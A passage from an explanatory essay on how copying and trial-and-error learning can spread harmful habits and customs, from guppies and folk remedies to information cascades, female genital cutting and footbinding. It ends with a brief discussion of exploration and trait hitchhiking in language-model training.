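| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

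Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of collective-minded agents, which earn enough for others to copy them. In the public-goods game, small groups also have a simpler advantage. The pot doubles whatever the group size, so a contributor gets back half of each point in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. A contributor therefore loses nearly twice as much per point in the larger group.

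The norm a group reaches also depends on whose earnings a learner compares. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which language models contribute towards a shared target to avoid a likely loss. When the researchers selected models by how well they did within a single group, the model that contributed least won, like the firm that produces most. With the risk of loss set at 0.9, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups picked at random. In larger populations made up of many such groups, selection favoured a different model at moderate and high risk.

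A group can also choose a rule openly instead of arriving at one by copying. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had groups of agents harvest a shared resource for up to 50 rounds. Some agents could see how well others were doing and learn from the high earners, some could propose and vote on a group rule, and some could do both or neither.

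Groups that could neither learn from high earners nor vote lasted 16 rounds on average before the resource ran out or an agent starved. Groups that could only learn from high earners lasted about 18 rounds, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Groups that could do both lasted about 23, so copying seems to have reduced the benefit of voting. Voting helped most where the agents started out selfish, with groups lasting 38 rounds. It helped GPT-4o much less, whose groups lasted about 17 rounds with voting alone, compared with 32 for the other two models.

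## How can copying spread a practice that harms those who adopt it?

In a public-goods game, copying the top earner hurts the group but benefits the copier. Copying can also spread practices that leave the copiers themselves worse off, but only under certain conditions, because people and animals usually drop what plainly hurts them.

### Habits that outlive their use

A behaviour can outlast the conditions that made it worthwhile. In Rogers's model this happens whenever the environment changes, because plain copiers never check what they copy. Real animals do check, but may not if checking is dangerous.

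Laland and Williams studied this in guppies, small fish that swim in groups. For *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy* (1998), they trained small groups of founders to reach a feeder by either a short route or a longer one that took more energy. They then replaced the founders with untrained fish, one a day for a week. Three days after the last founder had left, the groups whose founders had learned the long route still often took it, even though the short one was also open. Untrained fish in these groups also learned the short route more slowly than fish foraging alone.

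Kendal and colleagues think the fish stayed on the long route because a guppy that leaves its shoal is easy prey. Suppose the long route uses two more units of energy than the short one, and the risk of swimming alone is as bad as losing five units. A fish that switched alone would be worse off, though all of them would be better off if they switched together. The long route also led to food, so the fish never experienced the kind of failure that makes a critical learner explore.

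The experimenters created the bad habit, and it lasted days rather than generations. But it continued after the fish no longer had any contact with the founders, and only the influence of other fish sustained it.

### Remedies that stay on show

A remedy can spread because it doesn't work. Someone who recovers in a day stops taking it, so few people see it and can copy it, while someone who stays ill for weeks may keep taking it in front of many more people. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009) modelled this idea mathematically in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*.

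In the simplest version, people fall ill once and use the remedy only while they are ill. Other sick people who see them using it adopt it at a constant rate, without judging whether it works. Tanaka and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out how much an observer would need to know to judge the remedy, such as whether both people have the same illness and whether the other person would have recovered without it. Patients do judge the remedy by its effect on themselves, and the more slowly they recover, the more readily they give it up.

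A patient stops displaying the remedy after recovering, giving it up or dying. If we ignore deaths, which are rare in the model, each patient converts an average of

*b* / (*R* + *a*)

other people. Here *b* is the number converted per month of use, *R* is the monthly rate of recovery and *a* is the monthly rate of giving up. A better remedy raises *R*, so patients display it for less time, but it also lowers *a*, so fewer of them abandon it.

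The table below uses made-up numbers to show how the balance can tip either way. Each patient converts two people per month of use, and the illness lasts two months on average without treatment. As in the model, the rate at which patients give up falls exponentially as recovery speeds up. This rate is e^(−2*R*) for persistent patients and four times that for impatient ones.

| Effect of the remedy | Average length of illness | People converted by each persistent patient | People converted by each impatient patient |
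|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the illness | 4 months | 2.34 | 0.75 |
| None | 2 months | 2.30 | 1.01 |
| Halves the illness | 1 month | 1.76 | 1.30 |
| Cuts it to a quarter | 2 weeks | 0.99 | 0.96 |

If patients are persistent, the harmful remedy spreads fastest, just ahead of the useless one. If they are impatient, the harmful remedy dies out and a moderately good one spreads most. The remedy that cures fastest spreads poorly in both cases because few people see anyone using it.

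Bad remedies therefore spread only if patients are slow to abandon them. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people persist with a treatment if their community favours traditional remedies or if the treatment took a long time to learn. Good remedies spread more easily when people keep displaying them after recovering. They also spread more easily when the illness recurs, because people who have found a good remedy use it again each time. From this, Tanaka and colleagues predict that treatments people use only when ill will typically be less effective than those they also use when well.

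Whether useless treatments spread also depends on how people choose what to copy. If they mostly copied treatments that had worked for others, only effective ones would spread. If desperate patients tried treatments at random, regardless of how common each one was, useless treatments would survive but never become common, because patients would keep dropping them.

Tanaka and colleagues illustrate the model with examples but don't test it. Horse owners have treated lameness for millennia by "firing", or burning the tissue, and many still do, although trials have found it ineffective. Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines because the products were unsafe or didn't work. These examples show that bad treatments are common, but not that long displays made them common. Another explanation may be that people who would have recovered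 anyway credit the treatment they used.

A remedy that does nothing can still cause serious harm by delaying treatment that works. Tanaka and colleagues cite fears that people in Nigeria use traditional malaria remedies before or instead of effective drugs.

### Ignoring one's own evidence

The patients in that model know nothing about a remedy until they try it. But people who do have their own evidence may sensibly ignore it after seeing what others chose. Economists call this an information cascade, in which a person's best choice is the same whatever their own evidence suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of research on them.

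Suppose villagers decide one at a time whether to take a new tonic, which is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each has a private hint with a two in three chance of being right. They can see what earlier villagers chose, but not those villagers' hints or how the tonic affected them.

Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob can work out Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees with hers, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

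Suppose Ann and Bob both take the tonic, but Carol's hint is that it is harmful. Ann's choice makes the odds 2 to 1 that the tonic is good. Bob's choice is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. After seeing Ann take the tonic, he would take it five times in six if it were good and four times in six if it were harmful. His choice therefore raises the odds by a factor of 5/4, to 2.5 to 1. Carol's own hint then halves them to 1.25 to 1. She should take the tonic, though she can be only 56% sure it is good.

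Carol would have taken the tonic whatever her hint was, so Dan learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was. A thousand people may take the tonic because of what Ann and Bob did.

The chance that the village settles on the wrong choice is easy to calculate:

- Ann and Bob both choose wrongly with probability 2/9. Half of this comes from two wrong hints (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9), and half from Ann's wrong hint, Bob's right one and an unlucky coin toss (1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/9).
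- They both choose rightly with probability 5/9 (4/9 from two right hints and 1/9 from a lucky toss).
- They choose differently with probability 2/9. Their choices then cancel out, and Carol starts again in Ann's position.

Wrong and right cascades therefore occur in a ratio of 2 to 5, so about 29% of villages (2/7) settle on the wrong choice. A villager who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching others barely helps. If 101 villagers had shared their hints and followed the majority, they would have been wrong far less than 1% of the time.

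A slightly better-informed leader can make things worse. If Bob knows that Ann's hint is a little more reliable than his, he will follow her whatever his own hint is, and so will everyone else. The whole village then depends on one hint, which is wrong almost a third of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces the influence of senior judges on junior ones.

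Cascades like this form when people see others' choices but not their reasons or results, and have only a few options. If villagers could take any amount of the tonic, small differences in dose would usually reveal something about each person's hint. But patients offered a transplant can only accept or refuse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research which found that patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

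Cascades are also fragile. Anyone who understands a cascade knows that it rests on very little evidence, so one more public hint can change people's minds. The possibility that conditions have changed can have the same effect. A cascade alone therefore can't explain why a custom survives strong public evidence against it, although sanctions might.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, cascades are even more fragile than the theory predicts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2004), students guessed which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Each student drew one ball, which indicated the correct urn with a probability of either 5/9 or 6/9, and saw all the earlier guesses. Students earned $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one.

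Earlier experiments had used short sequences, in one case with only six people, so a cascade had little time to break. Goeree and colleagues used sequences of 20 and 40 people. In theory, almost every sequence should have ended in an unbroken cascade, but only 17 of the 206 shorter sequences and 8 of the 116 longer ones did.

The students who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it 84% of the time, so their choices gave useful information to those who followed. More than 21% of the wrong cascades that broke gave way to a right one, while fewer than 6% of the right ones gave way to a wrong one. These breaks did correct errors, but slowly, since most wrong cascades that broke were followed by another on the same wrong urn.

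One explanation is that people copy too little, as they do in other laboratory tasks. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should*, combined data from 13 cascade experiments. The average player went against their own hint only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1. Carol's odds are 1.25 to 1, so a typical player in her place would trust her own hint and the cascade wouldn't start. When following others was the better choice, players earned only 53% of what they could have.

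In a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that Weizsäcker estimated probabilities that the experimenters had told players, which could make sensible choices look like mistakes. But in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) also found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better than correct reasoning about probabilities did.

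This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps those who come later. In the tonic example, suppose that people always follow their hint, instead of tossing a coin, when it conflicts with the only useful earlier choice. The share of villages that settle on the wrong choice then falls from 2/7 to 1/5.

These experiments may understate the danger outside the laboratory because they give every player a signal without effort or risk. Someone deciding about a tonic may have to risk their health to get their own evidence, and in the models people rely more on others when information is harder to get. But people outside the laboratory can often ask others why they made a choice or how it turned out.

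### Copying the wrong things from successful people

Copying successful people avoids some of these problems if the learner can tell what made them successful. Often the learner can't, and the success may have been luck. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* points out that skill is hardest to recognise for the people who lack it and so need to learn.

Suppose 50 traders each hold a safe investment that gains 3% a year. Another 50 each make a separate bet that has a one in ten chance of doubling their money and otherwise loses 20% of it. The bet loses 8% on average, but there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the 50 gamblers doubles their money. A newcomer who copies the top trader will therefore almost always copy a gambler.

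Online platforms such as eToro show investors how well other traders have done and let them copy those traders directly. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) tested the effects in an experimental market. People took significantly more risk when they could see others' success, and more still when they could also copy others' trades. Taking more risk isn't always a mistake, but these participants took more because of information that partly reflected luck.

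When success is hard to see, people may choose whom to copy by prestige. According to *Formalising prestige bias*, research has linked prestige to job titles, certain kinds of clothing and confident behaviour. These signs are easier to see than success but are less reliable guides to competence.

People who copy a prestigious person can also pick up habits that had nothing to do with that person's success. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a star basketball player who wears a particular brand of shoe. They suggest that his endorsement may be less persuasive for unrelated products, which would limit the damage. But the Fijian villagers described earlier gave people credit in one skill for success in another, so the damage is probably not limited by much.

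The most serious harm that researchers have linked to this kind of copying is the rise in suicides that can follow a celebrity's suicide. *The Cultural Dynamics of Copycat Suicide* describes a proposal by Henrich and McElreath that people tend to copy those who are prestigious or similar to themselves. Both tendencies are useful on average, since prestigious people have usually earned their standing through behaviour that works, and similar people face similar problems. But mass media coverage also contributes to these suicides, and celebrities get far more of it than other people, so it is hard to separate the effect of prestige from that of publicity.

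A practice that leaves people with fewer surviving children would tend to die out if children learned only from their parents. But people also learn from teachers, friends and strangers, and Egozi and Ram note that this can maintain harmful traits. A celebrity's behaviour can reach millions of people whether or not the celebrity has children.

### Are harmful traditions rare in wild animals?

Field researchers have documented few harmful practices that spread among animals by copying, even though copying can spread them in many ways. In one striking recent case, white-faced capuchin monkeys on Jicarón, an island off Panama, began carrying off infant howler monkeys.

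Max Planck Society's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers* reports that Zoë Goldsborough, a doctoral researcher, was looking at camera footage from 2022 when she noticed a capuchin with a howler infant on his back. She searched tens of thousands of images and videos and found four infants, nearly all carried by one young male, whom she named Joker. The behaviour seemed to stop, but five months later it reappeared, and four other young males had taken it up. Over 15 months the five males carried at least 11 infants, for up to nine days at a time. The researchers saw four infants die and suspect that none survived, because the capuchins had no milk to give them.

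The males didn't eat the infants or play with them, and they got no extra attention from their group. The researchers saw no clear harm to the capuchins either, except that an infant might make it a little harder to use tools. In *Monkey Nappers* (2025), Goldsborough told Smithsonian Magazine that howlers are more docile than capuchins, so stealing a howler infant is probably less risky than stealing a capuchin one.

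The Jicarón case is therefore good evidence that a pointless and destructive habit can spread, but weak evidence that animals copy habits that harm them. The order in which the males took up the habit suggests copying but doesn't prove it. Other primates have occasionally done something similar. *Heterospecific social behavior in primates* describes three female spider monkeys that took turns carrying a howler infant, which they may have stolen and which later died. Jicarón differs in that the habit spread from one animal to others over many months.

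Harmful traditions are rare, and the usual explanation is that animals learn from their own experience to abandon them. Some experiments support this. In *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy* (Brown and Laland, 2002), untrained guppies learned to escape by following others that knew a route. They strongly preferred that route while their guides were present. Once the guides had gone, they lost this arbitrary preference and used the two available routes equally often, but they still escaped faster than fish that had never had trained guides. Similarly, the guppies in the two-feeder experiment described earlier copied a mistake only when avoiding it was risky.

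Tanaka's model gives a reason to expect few harmful feeding habits. If we treat hunger as the illness and food as the cure, the illness returns every day and nobody recovers without treatment. An animal with a poor technique stays hungry and soon tries something else, while one with a good technique keeps using it in front of others. Observers can also see how much food a technique produces, which is much easier than judging whether a medicine worked.

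But the shortage of documented cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have little firm evidence about how any animal tradition affects survival or reproduction. A habit that wasted 2% of an animal's energy would be very hard to detect in the wild, and one that quickly killed those who copied it might disappear before anyone recorded it. Even on Jicarón, where cameras had been running for five years, Goldsborough came across the first infant while looking through the footage.

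The objection is therefore strongest for habits whose results are quick and easy to see, such as ways of getting food. It is weaker where trying the alternative is dangerous, as it was for the guppies on the long route. It is weaker still for human customs such as food taboos and medical treatments, where people may never find out what would have happened if they had done something else.

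## Why do harmful customs last, and what ends them?

People sometimes keep a custom going even though they think it is harmful. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, describes a 1980 survey of 70 women and 40 men at university in Somalia about female genital cutting, which means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Of the women, 60% wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% planned to continue it with their own daughters. The researcher who ran the survey explained that "No one dares to be the first to abandon it."

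### How punishment can preserve any custom

Suppose everyone who follows a custom loses 2 points, and anyone who refuses loses 5 points times the share of the community that still enforces it. If everyone enforces it, refusers lose 5 points, so people follow the custom and lose 2. If only half enforce it, refusers lose 2.5 points, so people still lose less by following. The two losses are equal when 40% enforce it. Above that share the custom lasts, even if everyone would drop it without enforcement.

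If people who drop the custom also stop enforcing it, a small difference in how many people enforce it can decide the outcome. When 45% enforce it, people still do better by following the custom, so those who had dropped it go back to it and enforcement climbs towards 100%. When 35% enforce it, more people drop it and enforcement disappears. Both outcomes are stable once reached, but everyone is 2 points better off without the custom.

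Reformers can also raise the threshold. If people learn that following the custom actually loses them 3 points, it needs more than 60% enforcement to survive. If instead disapproval hurts half as much as before, it needs more than 80%.

None of this depends on what the custom is. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found that punishment could stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it helped the group. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, found that norms can be stable even when they leave both individuals and their group worse off.

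Punishing people takes effort and can make enemies. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who follow a rule but never punish anyone avoid these burdens while benefiting from other people's punishing. If everyone did this, enforcement would stop. Boyd and Richerson's solution is that people also punish those who fail to punish. Suppose that someone who scolds offenders loses half a point, and someone who doesn't loses 1 point times the share of the community who do. Scolding is then the better choice as long as more than half of the community does it. Fowler (2005) uses punishers of this kind in a model of cooperation. They penalise people who contribute but don't punish, though no more heavily than they penalise free riders.

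The result shows that a harmful custom can last, but not that punishment sustains any particular custom. Some sanctions also require no sacrifice from the punisher. For example, a mother who won't let her son marry a girl from a family that has broken with custom may only be looking after him.

### Cutting as a marriage convention

Mackie argues that marriage works this way in societies that practise infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, in which the cutter closes the wound and leaves only a small opening. Infibulation can cause infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Mackie suggests that it spread from societies where powerful men had many wives and slave concubines and wanted to be sure which children were theirs, and that families of lower rank adopted it to help their daughters marry upwards. This history is partly guesswork, and Mackie calls the origins obscure.

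Mackie's explanation of why the practice lasted doesn't depend on it. Once men believe that an uncut woman will be unfaithful, and parents believe that no man will marry one, each family has to conform. He compares this to driving, where nobody can safely switch sides of the road alone.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, put this argument into a simple model. A good marriage is worth *b* to a family and cutting costs it *c*. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If a share *p* of families cut, a cutting family can expect *pb* − *c* and a non-cutting family (1 − *p*)*b*. The two are equal when

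*p* = (*b* + *c*) / (2*b*).

If *b* is 5 and *c* is 2, each family gets 3 points when everyone cuts and 5 when nobody does, but the only family that refuses gets nothing. The threshold is 70%, so more than 30% of families would have to stop together before the rest had a reason to follow.

Some of Mackie's evidence fits this well. Families in one village in northern Sudan switched from infibulation to a milder form of genital cutting in about 1969. When an anthropologist studied the village, some of the older, infibulated women were still unmarried, although their younger sisters and cousins had found husbands. This suggests that women's marriage prospects depended on matching the current local practice.

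Mackie adds that people may not know how the practice harms them. Sudanese women told an interviewer that they urinated normally, and when she asked how long it took, the answer was "Normal-about 15 minutes." Every woman they knew had been through the same thing, so they had nothing to compare it with. He calls a belief a trap if people think testing it would be too dangerous. For example, some groups in Nigeria believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth.

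### Do communities split as the theory predicts?

If cutting is a marriage convention of this kind, either nearly all families in a community should cut or nearly none should. Efferson and colleagues tested this prediction in the Sudanese state of Gezira, after development agencies had already spent millions of dollars on programmes based on the theory.

The study covered about 2,300 girls who were starting primary school in 45 communities. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Parents might not answer questions about cutting honestly, so photographers took pictures of the girls' feet. Doctors also asked each girl whether and when she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

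In one of the 45 communities, every girl in the sample had undergone cutting. Rates in the other 44 were spread between none and all, with no gap separating cutting communities from non-cutting ones. A statistical model that gave each community its own rate fitted the data far better than one with two types of community.

A community could still contain two separate groups of families that each marry only among themselves, so Efferson and colleagues asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's cutting practices. In every community some said yes and others said no. They also extended their model to let families sort themselves into separate marriage groups, and it still predicted no stable mixture within a community. Finally, they tested how readily 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive and negative words. The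 scores formed a single cluster, whereas two competing norms should have produced two.

These communities may have been partway through a change, but according to the theory such changes are fast, so it would be odd to find 44 communities in the middle of one.

A better reply is that families differ in how many others must stop before they will. Novak (2017), in *Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, developed a theory of this kind and tested it on data from 7,500 women in Burkina Faso. If these thresholds differ enough, a community where some families cut and others don't can be stable, even though every family cares what the others do. The Sudanese data are therefore evidence against a single tipping point shared by everyone, but not against social pressure in general. Efferson and colleagues themselves say that marriage prospects matter to some families.

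Differences between households seem to matter. *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) cites a study of 13 West African countries that attributed 87% of the variation in the persistence of female genital cutting to individuals and households.

In *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) found social influence but no convention of cutting. They interviewed 5,163 adults in nine neighbouring areas. Only 6.3% wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and only 0.5% thought their neighbours would approve of it. But people who wanted it tended to chat with, respect or borrow money from others who did, which suggests that the preference still spreads between people who know each other.

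Cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, so some people may have hidden their views. Support in the same population was an estimated 22% in 2016, when measured indirectly. The practice was already in decline, and families no longer required it for marriage. The study is therefore good evidence about why some support remains, but weaker evidence about what sustained cutting when nearly everyone did it.

### Does anyone gain from cutting?

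In Mackie's account, ordinary men and women would all be better off without female genital cutting, but the anthropologists Howard and Gibson reported in 2017 that some women seem to benefit from it. According to IBTimes UK, they found that in West African communities where cutting is common, cut women have more surviving children than uncut women. Howard told WNYC's *Study: A New Strategy To Stop Female Genital Mutilation* that cut women in such societies also have higher status, more support from other women and better marriage opportunities.

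This is compatible with Mackie's marriage model, in which a family that cuts its daughters does better than one that refuses when everyone else cuts, yet all families would gain if the practice ended. Howard and Gibson compared women who lived under the custom, so their results can't show whether the community would be better off without it. Uncut women in these places may also differ from cut women in other ways, such as wealth or ethnic background.

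Nature Middle East (2017) reports that female genital cutting is already declining in ethnic groups where fewer than half of women have undergone it. Howard and Gibson expect that pushing it below 50% in other groups would start the same decline. They may be right, but the pattern doesn't by itself show a tipping point at 50%, because any custom in long decline will eventually fall below that level.

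A harmful custom may benefit one member of a family and injure another. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a study of a radio campaign in Egypt that warned of the health risks of female genital cutting between 1994 and 2003. Women whose villages could receive the broadcasts were 13% less likely to have been cut, and their bride price, the payment a groom's side makes at marriage, was 25% lower. Parents who give up cutting may therefore lose money, while their daughters avoid the injury.

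Other families value cutting for reasons unrelated to marriage, for instance because they think their religion requires it or that it makes a girl feminine. Telling these families that their neighbours have stopped may have little effect. Motives also differ between societies. Gibson (2024) notes that cutting doesn't always restrict women's sexual behaviour, and that some societies that practise it put less value on virginity.

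### What ended footbinding in China?

Mackie based his hopes for ending genital cutting on the history of footbinding, which lasted about a thousand years in China and then mostly disappeared within a generation. Mothers bent their young daughters' smaller toes under their feet and bandaged the feet tightly for years, leaving them about four inches long. Imperial edicts against the practice in 1665 and 1847 failed. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

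Mackie gives much of the credit for ending footbinding to societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Missionaries founded the first in 1874, and a Chinese society that began in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The promise about sons matters in his theory because it guaranteed that girls with natural feet would have possible husbands. The societies also taught that footbinding was harmful and that the rest of the world did not practice it, which reduced the number of families that had to give it up before others in the marriage market would follow.

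The anthropologist Hill Gates thinks girls' work explains footbinding better. Girls with bound feet could still spin and weave at home, and she found that footbinding was more common where girls did this work. It declined as factories began to make cheaper cloth. Almost none of the women she surveyed recalled hearing propaganda against footbinding, so she doubts that the anti-footbinding societies made much difference outside the cities and the elite.

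Mackie replies that the two explanations are compatible, and that elite fashions may have influenced villagers who had never heard of the societies. He also argues that footbinding ended suddenly and for good, while other customs affecting women changed slowly and unevenly.

The speed of the change is decent evidence that families were watching each other, but it doesn't show what started the change. If bound feet no longer kept girls at useful work, footbinding would have become a greater burden on families, and in the earlier example a custom is easier to end when it is a greater burden. Gates's survey weakens the case that the pledges caused the change more than it weakens the case that footbinding was a marriage convention.

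### Attempts to end cutting

Villages in Senegal came up with a similar pledge without having heard of Mackie's article. He later wrote that the pledge "had succeeded unequivocally in Malicounda", one of the first villages to make it, and that neighbouring villages then devised their own.

The charity Tostan runs a three-year programme in rural Senegal. *The evolution of social norms interventions for health promotion* (2021) explains that the programme starts with discussions among about 50 people, and the group grows until it is confident enough to adopt new practices in public. Researchers who studied the programme suggested it reduced cutting by changing norms, but it also dealt with many other problems in the villages, so it is a poor test of public pledges. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers on the Sudanese study, warned in an article from the University of Zurich that a public declaration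 may simply gather the families already inclined to stop.

A trial in Sierra Leone separately tested two ways to reduce female genital cutting, which is part of Bondo, a ceremony there in which girls join a women's society. In some communities, a local organisation held meetings about the pros and cons of cutting. In others, it encouraged people to keep the ceremony but replace the cutting with another sign of membership of their choice. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that three years later each approach had lowered a girl's chance of being cut by 7 to 8 percentage points, or about 23%.

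In Sudan, Vogt and colleagues (2016) made four films about an extended family whose members disagree about whether to continue female genital cutting. The films presented this as a dispute among local people, so that viewers wouldn't feel outsiders were attacking their culture. The films improved viewers' attitudes towards uncut girls, and one had a relatively lasting effect. But the experiments measured attitudes, so they don't show whether any family stopped cutting.

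Changing how people feel about female genital cutting may matter more than starting a chain reaction. Kudo compared Burkina Faso, whose government had campaigned against the practice, with neighbouring Mali, and suspects that cutting declined in Burkina Faso because people's preferences changed.

A milder practice can sometimes help people abandon a harsher one. La Ferrara (2025) compares the benefit of each switch with the disapproval it brings. Suppose families value infibulation at 0, a milder form of genital cutting at 2 and no cutting at 4. Where everyone infibulates, stopping would gain a family 4 points but bring 5 points of disapproval, so nobody stops. Switching to the milder form gains 2 points and brings only 1 point of disapproval, so people switch. Stopping would then gain them another 2 points, and if it brings only 1 more point of disapproval, they will stop too.

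But if the second step brings 3 points of disapproval, the community gets stuck at the milder form. This can happen even when stopping directly would have been worthwhile. Suppose stopping directly brought only 3.5 points of disapproval, for a net gain of 0.5. Families would still choose the milder form because its net gain is 1, and would then have no reason to go further.

### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

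In the first example, a custom can survive with less than 40% enforcement if people think enforcement is higher. The easiest way to end it is then to tell them the actual level.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) ran an experiment with 500 married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. In private, 87% of the men supported women working outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of those who weren't. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the first group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the second, but employment had not clearly risen.

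Correcting people's beliefs about each other works only if those beliefs are wrong. In the Ethiopian communities that Myers and colleagues studied, most people already knew that few of their neighbours wanted cutting, so correcting beliefs would have changed little. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that in India, videos meant to reassure the families of female teachers about the job had no effect on attitudes. They suggest that the videos may have been too brief, that families may have distrusted them because an employer had paid for them, or that the pressure came from a wider community that didn't see them.

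### Whom should a campaign persuade?

In 2018 Centola and colleagues tested how large a minority it takes to overturn a convention. Groups of 20 to 30 people online earned money by agreeing with partners on a name for a face in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who insisted on a different one. When these made up about a quarter of the group or more, everyone else switched, but smaller minorities failed. (Researchers have since run similar tests with AI agents.)

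A quarter isn't a general rule. One name was as good as another, so the only reason to resist a new one was that others were using the old one. But people disagree about which tradition is better, as Efferson, Vogt and Fehr point out in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*.

Campaigns often begin with the people most willing to change, but this can waste effort. Suppose that ten families practise a custom. One will stop once one other family has stopped, the next once two have, and so on up to eight. The last two will stop once nine have. The campaign can persuade only one family. If it picks the most willing, nobody follows, because the next family is waiting for two to stop. If it picks the family that was waiting for five, the four more willing families follow one after another, but no others do. If it picks one of the two most resistant families,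 all the others follow. If it picks a family at random, an average of 5.6 families stop, including the one it persuaded.

But resistant families are hard to persuade. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people who most favoured cutting beforehand were the least likely to respond. People also tend to associate with others who share their views, so a change that starts among the most resistant families may never reach anyone else. Efferson and colleagues simulated such clustering and found that targeting people at random generally worked best. Random targeting also means a campaign does not have to find out everyone's views first.

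People's views before the campaign began often mattered more than whom it targeted. If most people were strongly attached to the custom, few followed the families that the campaign had persuaded, whichever ones those were. A campaign could still persuade more families directly, but it couldn't rely on them to persuade the rest.

A harmful custom is even harder to end when it marks a group's identity. In 1956 a council of male leaders in Kenya's Meru district, whom many people saw as pawns of the colonial government, banned genital cutting. Thousands of people defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. In the simulations, people who wanted to differ from another group usually kept the custom because the other group had dropped it. Efferson and colleagues therefore advise reformers to separate the custom from the identity first. The Sierra Leone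 meetings about keeping the Bondo ceremony without the cutting tried something similar, but they reduced cutting no more than the meetings about its pros and cons did.

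## Where does trial and error go wrong as a teacher of conduct?

Harmful customs can last because nobody dares to try the alternative. But people who try things for themselves can learn the wrong lesson from the results, and so can AI models that learn from reward.

### Giving up too soon

Suppose an option gives either 3 points or −1, with equal chance, and doing nothing gives 0. The option is worth 1 point on average, so a learner should keep choosing it. But a learner that quits if its first try loses a point will abandon the option half the time and never find out that it is better on average than doing nothing.

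Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one.

Collecting more results before deciding helps a lot. A learner that always tries the option three times first will have lost points overall only one time in eight.

Learners that rely on trial and error mostly err by underrating options. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that if a learner overrates an option, it keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but if it underrates the option, it stays away and never gets the information that would correct the belief.

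Denrell shows that the bias remains even if learners choose a disliked option less often instead of abandoning it. Suppose those who start with a gain try the option nine more times, and those who start with a loss try it once more. The first group will estimate its value at 1.2 points on average, and the second at 0. The average estimate across all learners is then 0.6, although the true value is 1.

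Denrell and March offered the effect as another explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk. An option that always gives half a point never disappoints learners, so they may come to prefer it to the risky option, which gives twice as much on average, even if they don't mind risk.

The effect could also start a food taboo. If the newcomer to the fishing village eats the reef fish once and happens to catch a stomach bug the same day, she may avoid a harmless fish for life, and her children may copy her.

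AI models in training have a related problem, because a grader can reward only what a model does. The post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motives, as well as which behaviours, the reward ever evaluates. If a model gives a certain kind of honest answer once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 attempts won't include one.

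### Crediting the wrong thing

A learner can also credit a success to something that only coincided with it. A fisherman who taps his boat before an unusually good catch may keep tapping. Some later catches will be good too, so he won't discover his mistake unless he sometimes skips the tap and compares the catches.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe something similar in language models. When training makes high-scoring answers more likely, any trait those answers happen to share becomes more common too. The researchers found that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait. For a trait that is visible in the model's answers, the change in one training step is

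Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly an answer shows it, and *ω* is the factor by which the training step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to show the trait more strongly.

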